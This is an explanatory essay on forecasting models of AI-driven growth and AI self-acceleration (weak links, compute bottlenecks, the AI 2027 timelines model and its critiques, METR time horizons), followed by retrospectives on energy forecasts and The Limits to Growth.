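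In the last part of their paper, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which then speeds up automation, and run the model under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060, meaning that growth accelerates until the equations no longer describe a real economy. Both versions contain weak links, but in the second, AI eventually takes over the last human tasks, removing the limit they placed on growth. A σ below 1 therefore slows growth, but whether it prevents an explosion depends on whether AI can eventually do every task.

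A forecaster who has settled on 0.3 must still decide which industry's history AI will resemble. The forecaster can't make that choice from historical data, because the data include both industries.

The estimates are also still changing. The abstract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) in February said that machines' productivity had grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour and everything else. The draft of 29 March says it grew at least 3 points faster than labour's, and warns that the numbers may change.

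Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. But a forecaster can also disagree with Jones about timing. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), notes that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

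Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since breaking one link can damage the whole chain. His examples are attacks on the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the two-task formula, if sabotage cuts the second task's output from 1 to 0.1, total output falls by 90 per cent when σ is 0.5 and by 12 per cent when σ is 2.

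### Twenty-seven observations and two answers

Whether AI can speed up its own development depends on a similar number. AI companies make progress by combining researchers with compute, meaning the chips on which they run experiments. If AI systems become as good as human researchers, a company could run huge numbers of them, but they would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what happens next if the company buys no more chips. Their equation for the quality of algorithms, A, is

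dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

The exponent φ determines whether ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve (below 1) or easier (above 1), and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Research effort combines compute and researchers with an elasticity of σ. Better algorithms also let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so A affects its own growth both through φ and through the number of researchers.

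They define an intelligence explosion as explosive growth of A. The table gives their condition for one in each case, where γ is the weight of compute in research effort. The last two columns show an example with φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

| Elasticity | Explosion if | Left side in the example | Growth rate of A once A is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4 | 6% of its starting value |
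| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8 | 40% of its starting value |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2 | 250% of its starting value |

This is the growth equation with the knife-edge exponent again, and σ determines the exponent. When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, and extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. An explosion would then need φ above 1, which would mean a constant number of human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu think that implausible, so in practice the outcome depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

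They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other. On this reading σ is 2.58, so when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company uses about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee.

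But a company building larger models may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while the biggest model becomes 100 times bigger. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second specification that counts experiments instead of raw compute, by adding each company's training compute as a control. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

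Adding one variable to the model takes an explosion from plausible to nearly ruled out, using the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu can't say which specification is correct. The first fits the data better, but if it were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the answer.

The data are also weaker than the precise figures suggest. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio were constant, getting it wrong wouldn't matter, because the error would shift all the observations equally. But the assumption also implies that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed. Once the second specification controls for training compute, the only variation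 left to explain is in the companies' headcounts, and the −0.10 comes from that.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a newer estimate that OpenAI put only 10 per cent of its research and development compute into final training runs in 2024, and the other 90 per cent into experiments. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, describes their 2025 findings as inconclusive. It says a company could settle the matter by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute and measuring what each team achieves, or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much more they would get done with twice as much of either. Only a handful of companies could run such a test, and none has.

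### When the same elasticity hardly matters

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a very different verdict on σ. Tadepalli separates two ways in which AI can improve. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do. An explosion needs both to grow fast enough compared with research staff:

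efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability returns = shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

Both must be above 1. With Tadepalli's central figures, the first is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and the second is 3.45. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, and 49 per cent of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. Knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing σ exactly would remove 2 per cent.

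The σ in these draws ranged only from 0 to 0.83, so every draw assumed weak links. This restriction makes little difference here. Even with σ at zero, the central figures give capability returns of 1.35, which is still enough. With σ above 1, the human-only tasks would no longer hold research back. The outcome would then depend on efficiency alone, and 56 per cent of the draws would pass instead of 49.

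σ matters so little because Tadepalli chose to count only the chips that run AI researchers as compute. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and those were the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second specification. Random draws within one model can't account for a mechanism it leaves out, so the 2 per cent would be a poor guide for anyone who thinks experiments are the real constraint.

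Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing σ by asking only how strong the feedback is at present. They multiply three numbers: how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, how much research effort increases when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips or staff. They put the first number at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, the second must be more than 1/6.5, which means that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many AI tests, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

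Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and over a similar period the company's staff came to report that AI made them up to four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

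That conclusion depends on the tripling. The same paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the first number rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, so 9 per cent would be more than enough. There are reasons to doubt this reversal too. Staff probably overestimated their gains, and research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But the published evidence is consistent with either answer, and Cunningham and colleagues attach a list of figures that AI companies could release to reduce the uncertainty.

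### Features the growth models leave out

The online critique that prompted one economist's complaint about journal reviewers raises a more basic objection. Its writer thinks the mathematics in papers about advanced AI is usually right and matters little. Economists reduce an extremely complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the choice of what to keep does most of the work. According to the critic, four assumptions that suit an economy of humans may fail in an economy full of advanced AI:

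- Only people consume. If AI systems came to own capital and have goals, their spending would presumably count as consumption too.
- People's preferences are fairly stable. A much more capable AI might change what people want, as parents do with a five-year-old.
- Property is secure. In practice property is often an entry in a database, backed by a state that can enforce it, so the assumption is really about who holds power.
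- Capital and labour are different things. AI can multiply like machines and learn new tasks like workers, and people might own it or it might own itself.

One commenter on the critique agreed with its general claim but was disappointed that it gave so few examples of published conclusions that fail. They doubted that consumption by AI, or AI's influence on human preferences, would undercut forecasts of explosive growth or of a shrinking share of income for workers. That seems right about both AI effects. An economy could grow by 15 per cent a year whether people or machines did the spending, although who did it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether such growth was desirable. Insecure property could change the growth figure, because investors who expect to lose their factories build fewer of them. As for capital and labour, Jones and Tonetti already let machines take over workers'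 tasks, and the distinction that matters in their model is between slow and fast improvement.

The critic does give one good example. Economists often argue that people will keep their jobs even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, since an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. But an AI system can start another copy of itself to do the typing. The secretary's work is then worth only what the extra copy costs, which could be thousands of times less than the minimum wage. Comparative advantage still holds, but it no longer implies that people can live on their wages.

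To show how omissions add up, the critic imagines an analysis that ignores ten considerations, any of which could reverse its result. If the usual view of each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the ten assumptions are independent, and they probably aren't. If AI remains a tool, it won't own capital, spend money or threaten anyone's property, so several of the assumptions hold together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI remains a tool, and that each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of holding if it does and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. Each assumption still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 17 per cent, almost thirty times the 0.6 per cent found by multiplying. The critic also mentions that some papers rely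 on assumptions that are unlikely to be true at the same time, in which case the chance could be lower than 0.6 per cent.

A second difficulty is that a wrong assumption doesn't guarantee a wrong conclusion. If each failed assumption simply reversed a yes-or-no answer, two failures would cancel out. With ten independent assumptions, the answer would then be right about half the time, which is far better than 0.6 per cent but no better than chance.

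The critic recommends either following every important consideration, even into politics and military technology, or making a narrow claim and stating its limits clearly. Korinek and colleagues do the second. They stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics, and they list other omissions, including catastrophic risks, politics and financial crises. Readers who see only the 15.4 per cent figure in a headline won't learn about these limits.

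## Should a model include a factor for which there are no data?

Korinek and colleagues stated that they had left robotics out of their growth scenarios, while the online critic wanted economists to follow every important consideration. Many modellers face this choice because nobody has measured some factors that clearly matter. Suppose a railway company might build a station in the town. The modeller can leave the station out, which amounts to forecasting that it will attract nobody, or add 8,000 newcomers without any measurement to support that figure.

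Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics (the simulation of firms and cities as networks of feedback), argued in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) that a rough guess is better than leaving a variable out for lack of data. Omitting it, he reasoned, amounts to saying that it has no effect, which is probably the only value known to be wrong. Metcalf and Stock made the same argument about the cost of carbon.

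Leaving a factor out can amount to assuming that its past trend will continue, rather than that it has no effect. If the town's growth rate comes from twenty years of records, and the bus service improved throughout, a model without buses assumes that the service will go on improving at the same pace. Including a guess can also cause problems, because once it is in the equations it looks like any other number and can outweigh the measured ones. A forecast about AI ran into both problems, and its builders have since publicly revised it several times.

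### Forty-five months to infinity

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They described 2027 as the most likely single year but said their median dates were somewhat later. With the story they published a model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as people do and at a thirtieth of the cost.

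The simpler version of the model starts from measurements by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops to a chosen level. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent success and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. The forecast estimates when the 80 per cent horizon will reach the superhuman coder's level, which Jurkovic put at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years.

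Each forecaster gave a probability of roughly 40 per cent to a curve in which every doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Another way to see this is that the doubling time shrinks by a tenth of a month every month, and after 45 months none of it is left. If T₀ is the first doubling time and α the reduction, the horizon becomes infinite at T₀/α. The starting horizon H₀ doesn't appear in that expression. It only scales the curve:

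H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α at 0.1 the exponent is about −6.6. The table compares this curve with one that doubles every 4.5 months for ever.

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 220 hours | 19 billion hours |
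| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The curves are almost the same for the first year. After three years, the curve with a constant doubling time gives a week and a half of work, and the accelerating curve gives about five years. Acceleration also makes other disagreements matter much less. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times Jurkovic's, which delays the forecast by more than two years if the doubling time is constant but by less than eight months on the accelerating curve.

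### A physicist's objections

The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym. The published forecast described the curve only in words, so titotal worked out the equation above. Someone else had rerun the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

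The simulation drew most of its parameters at random thousands of times, to allow for uncertainty, but it fixed α at exactly 10 per cent in every run. An α of 5 per cent would put infinity at 90 months and one of 15 per cent at 30, so the runs held constant one of the numbers that mattered most. (The caption on a graph that accompanied the scenario gave 15 per cent, which added to the confusion.)

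titotal also found the reasons for acceleration thin. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if an early model sat unreleased for seven months and a recent one for only a month, the two were further apart in development than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than the graph of release dates shows. Another reason was that horizons had recently been doubling faster, but this rested on a few points and could have been a one-off gain. Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that people find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one day to two. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can do a week's job by following tutorials, whereas a year's job needs experience, and AI models have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

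Even if progress is accelerating, the data don't show which curve it is on. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six such scenarios, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring the points it missed, put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never.

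The most useful objection was to another factor without data, the speed-up of AI research by AI itself. The model put this at about 10 per cent in 2025 and let it grow steeply towards the arrival of the superhuman coder. Nobody can check the later values yet, but a guess about the future often has implications for the past that can be tested. Running the same equation backwards, titotal found it implied that progress in 2025 was already 66 per cent faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3 to 30 per cent.

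### A least bad model

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied jointly and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the errors. They agreed that it would be good to test more of the model against data, but said that this wasn't feasible while including all the factors they considered highly relevant. They argued that their model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it showed readers where the dates in the scenario came from and allowed people like titotal to criticise it.

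Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the use of judgement alongside data with a fair example. A second version of their model relied partly on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1.0 marks a reference solution. When titotal fitted an S-curve to AI scores so far, the curve levelled off at about 0.5. They thought it senseless to give weight to that ceiling when they knew that 1.0 was achievable. But titotal also had a point, because the simulation used neither ceiling. The forecasters entered their own dates for when AI would master RE-Bench, and their write-up didn't make this clear.

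Both sides conceded points. Lifland and Kokotajlo dropped the argument about release dates and accepted that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model. They called their choice of accelerating curve "fairly arbitrary", though they found titotal's alternative less plausible. A revised version already varied α. It moved the median to 2029 or 2030 but still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. titotal accepted that a curve which ends in infinity can still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, and withdrew the claim that the forecasters had left one parameter out of their write-up.

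One commenter suspected that the technical details were free parameters tuned to support what the forecasters already believed. Lifland answered that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. Such admissions are rare in the sources on modellers' preferences. The model also influenced beliefs, since Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 largely because of it.

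Lifland and Kokotajlo's case for including the factor is stronger than the case against it. METR's plain exponential leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, and few people who expect AI to write most software would put that effect at zero. But deciding to include a factor doesn't settle how to represent it. If nobody knows whether doublings will get shorter, a range for α that includes zero would reflect that uncertainty. Most of titotal's criticism is aimed at the choice to fix α at 10 per cent on one branch and exactly zero on the other.

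### Five years later, then back to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a rebuilt model in December 2025. With Lifland's central parameters, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group broke the delay down roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
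| Smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Limited chips for experiments, a factor the old model left out | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of a year came directly from METR's newer measurements at 80 per cent success, which had risen more slowly than the old model predicted. The group said that changes to the modelling had shifted its views more than new evidence had. The second row supports Forrester's point, because the old model left out the possibility that research would get harder as the easy discoveries ran out. This amounted to assuming that it wouldn't, and the modellers hadn't noticed the assumption. The last row is the bottleneck that made such a difference to Whitfill and Wu's elasticity.

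Two of the largest corrections came from factors the forecasters had left out, although critics had accused them of putting in too much. Both happened to push the forecast later. The disputed acceleration stayed in as an option that users could switch off. Replacing it with a plain exponential, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, would still have delayed the predicted date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.

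Lifland also allowed for missing factors without adding an equation. The model's median for full automation of coding was late 2030, and he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes and limitations that he couldn't name. He had made a similar adjustment to the original model and thought it had served him well. A forecaster who does this accepts that the list of factors is incomplete, but nobody else can check the size of the adjustment, and an unnamed omission could as easily have justified an earlier date.

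In 2026 the evidence did point the other way. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that basing the forecast on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve.

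They preferred to start from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put it at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and took 20 as the level of full automation. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. This method replaces an unmeasurable threshold with a quantity that people can at least try to measure, but they don't yet agree on its current value. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

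METR then examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent.

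They responded by running several methods side by side. Each gives a date for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to study | July or September 2027 |
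| Trend in the speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The five methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of them depend on figures from one company. The first method also keeps its equations, even though they had made the 1.7 look unlikely. Discarding the runs that missed the 1.7 leaves those with unusual parameter values, and if the equations are wrong, those runs may be no better a guide than the rest. Lifland and colleagues examined both the parameter values and the equations and came to no strong conclusion about which was at fault.

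The speed-up is now based on data, an improvement on the guess of 2025, but outsiders cannot examine the data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

### Which curve is ahead?

METR has kept measuring time horizons since the forecast appeared. In February 2026 its first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent success and just over one hour at 80 per cent. The table compares these with the two 2025 curves, which start from the best model's horizons at the time (one hour at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent) and run for eleven months.

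| Success rate | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 hours | 6.3 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours | about 1 hour |

Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of both curves at 50 per cent success but behind both at 80 per cent, the rate the forecast used. Its 50 per cent horizon was about 14 times as long as its 80 per cent horizon, compared with four times in early 2025. The full 2025 forecasting model also added the speed-up from AI research to both curves, so its forecasts were higher than the ones in the table.

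The measurements are also noisy at the long task lengths that matter here. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for the same model, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval spans a factor of 12, and its lower end is close to both curves, which differed by less than a fifth at that point. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). An enlarged set raised the number of longer ones from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), which is still a small sample for judging a model that can work for a day.

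METR updated its measurements again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of them are still improving exponentially, as on the constant-doubling curve. But the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, so a horizon measured on the new set can't simply be placed on a curve that starts from the old one.

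Treating every doubling as an equal step has a further problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose at a nearly constant rate. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved at a steady pace would have appeared to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes, so some of the acceleration that impressed the forecasters in 2025 may have come from the scale. Fithian's curve also shows no sign that doublings get easier as tasks get longer, at least within the range of the tasks.

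By November 2027 the curves will be about 25-fold apart, at roughly 140 and 3,500 hours. Even METR's noisy measurements should be enough to distinguish them, if METR can still measure tasks that long. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would more or less have to give up by 2027, because longer tasks are far more expensive to build and to time people on. In that case, testing the curve's shape would be possible in principle but too expensive.

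Time horizons largely leave out judgement, because most of the tasks have been ones whose success is easy to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. When AI models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures from inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 114 times Google's. Part of the ratio arises because the companies used different tasks from METR's. But a forecast of when AI will automate research has to assume something about how test scores carry over to real work, and a hundredfold gap between test scores and real work is larger than the gap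 that will separate the two curves in November 2027.

The scenario's record is similarly mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on quantitative measures at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and the August update put it at 70 to 90 per cent. In November the same group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecast has been too fast on most of the measures that could be extrapolated but, if METR is right about Anthropic, too slow on the speed-up from AI, which the forecasters had to guess.

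### What extra detail does to the margin of error

*Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Arnald Puy and colleagues, 2022) makes a general argument about adding detail to models, including detail that no data exist to check. A model's effective dimensions are, roughly, the number of inputs that make a real difference to its output, with allowance for how strongly they interact. Puy and colleagues showed mathematically that adding detail generally raises this number, so more detailed models tend to give more uncertain estimates. They recommend recording how the uncertainty changes at each stage of a model's development, so that its builders can judge whether the extra detail suits its purpose and data.

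Suppose a forecast multiplies independent inputs, each known to within a factor of two. With one input, the forecast is known to within a factor of two; with four, a factor of four; and with nine, a factor of eight. A modeller who wants a narrow range therefore has a reason to leave inputs out.

But the narrow range would be misleading, because the other eight inputs remain uncertain even if the model omits them. Adding a factor can also reduce uncertainty if its value is known. Without a land ceiling, growth of 1.5 per cent instead of 2 changes the town's population after 75 years by about 68,000, while with a ceiling of 100,000 the same change in early growth changes it by about 5,000. A ceiling taken from a map therefore makes the forecast more precise, but a guessed ceiling would only make it look more precise.

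In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a related trade-off in writing the scenario. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is useful to work out specific possibilities in detail, even unlikely ones. This is a good reason to write a scenario, but a weaker reason to put an exact number into a model that outputs a probability, because readers will mistake the detail for knowledge.

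The rebuilt AI model has many more inputs than the 2025 version, but the width of its forecasts depends heavily on who is using it. In August 2026 its three authors each combined the model with their own judgement to forecast when coding would be fully automated. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was about 3 years for Kokotajlo, 23 for Halstead and 43 for Lifland.

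## What happened when the data finally arrived?

Most people who model the distant future never find out how accurate they were, but a few models are now old enough to compare with the data. In the 1960s and 1970s researchers published dozens of forecasts of American energy use in 2000, and in 1972 a team at MIT ran a model of the whole world forward to 2100. Later data have clearly ruled out some of the choices behind these models. Nobody can yet tell which of the other rival choices were better, because their results haven't differed noticeably.

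### American energy use in 2000

For several decades before 1973, American energy use grew in step with GDP. Anyone forecasting energy use for the year 2000 had to decide whether this would continue, and the past data contained no break in the pattern to learn from. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared the forecasts with actual energy use.

| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
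|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute, 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West for the US government, before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| Actual use | 103 | |

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would grow 3.6 per cent a year, about the rate of the previous two decades. Two oil shocks then made energy expensive, and Americans used less of it for each dollar of output. The Department of Energy later reviewed dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range.

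Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast is the most instructive because its price assumptions were close to the actual prices. They estimated from past data how energy use responds to factors such as prices and income, and assumed that in 2000 oil would cost roughly $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. The forecast was still 63 per cent too high. Other researchers later found that models of this type give the right consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. They blamed the models' structure, which did not allow for expensive energy leading people to develop more efficient technology.

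The data were therefore inconsistent with a fixed link between energy and output, but they were a poor guide to which forecaster had understood the economy. The 1963 study was almost exactly right about 1980 because its growth rate was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s, and the errors cancelled out. The physicist Amory Lovins came very close to the total for 2000 with a scenario meant to show that a low-energy future was possible. But his scenario had energy use falling by then, with renewables supplying 26 per cent of it and nuclear power none. In reality energy use was rising, renewables supplied 7 per cent, and nuclear plants were still running.

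DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2012), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, summarize such retrospectives as showing that the models have "little skill" in predicting outcomes of interest. This is a fair summary, but it adds no new test because it relies on the same evidence, from Craig and colleagues and one other review. They doubt that better scoring is possible, because nobody can wait 30 years to check a planning tool's results, and the economy will change in the meantime in ways the model leaves out.

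### The Limits to Growth

The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a bestseller by Donella Meadows and three colleagues. Its model, World3, used Forrester's system dynamics. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, writes World3 in much the same form as Lucas's standard model of an economy, but with about 150 variables, chiefly population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. The computer calculates the values at each step from the previous ones. In the standard run, the economy grows until resources become scarce. Industry then has to put more and more of its capital into extracting them, leaving less for farms, schools, hospitals and new factories. Food and output fall, and then population falls.

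The assumed size of the resource stock and the absence of prices strongly shaped the results, and data from 1972 could settle neither assumption. Economists such as Robert Solow thought prices would rise as resources ran short and push industry towards substitutes. Nordhaus attacked this family of models in 1973, in an article subtitled "Measurement without Data". Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* quotes the economists Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, who complained that any reflection of reality soon fades, "but the computer keeps right on charting precise lines for nearly 150 years".

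When the team published a new version in 1992, Nordhaus found seven changes. The modellers had, for instance, cut the lifetime of farmland from 6,000 years to 1,000 and let industry invest in reducing pollution, but kept the structure. He reports that in the new baseline food per head peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over the next three decades. Industrial output per head peaks around 2010 and then shrinks by about 4 per cent a year.

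No such fall in food happened, although the team's later work moved the turning points. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared data available in 2019 with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. For each of ten variables, Herrington gave a point to the closest scenario if it was within 20 per cent of the actual value and 50 per cent of the actual rate of change. Tied scenarios each got a point.

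| Scenario | Main assumption | Outcome by 2100 | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and very rapid technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same, plus small families and a deliberate limit on output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

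The two leading scenarios, a collapse and a fairly soft landing, are one point apart. Herrington explains that they hardly differ before 2020 and that a few more years of data could change the count. The technology scenario, for example, scored for human welfare only because its error in the rate of change was 40 per cent, below the limit of 50. The other three scenarios had errors of 62 per cent or more. Nearly half a century after the book came out, the data could not show whether the world was heading for collapse.

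Checking how much of the world's resources is left cannot separate the first two scenarios, because both count the stock as 100 per cent in 1900 and predict the same percentage remaining each year. The actual percentage depends on an estimate of the original stock, and the estimates Herrington used put the model anywhere from 15 per cent too low to 15 per cent too high.

The data did more to show that the model was wrong about food than to show which scenario fit best. In all four scenarios food per head was already falling, while the real supply of calories per head was still rising. In Herrington's figures, the error in the rate of change for food per head ranges from −193 to −342 per cent, and any error below −100 per cent means that the model and the world moved in opposite directions.

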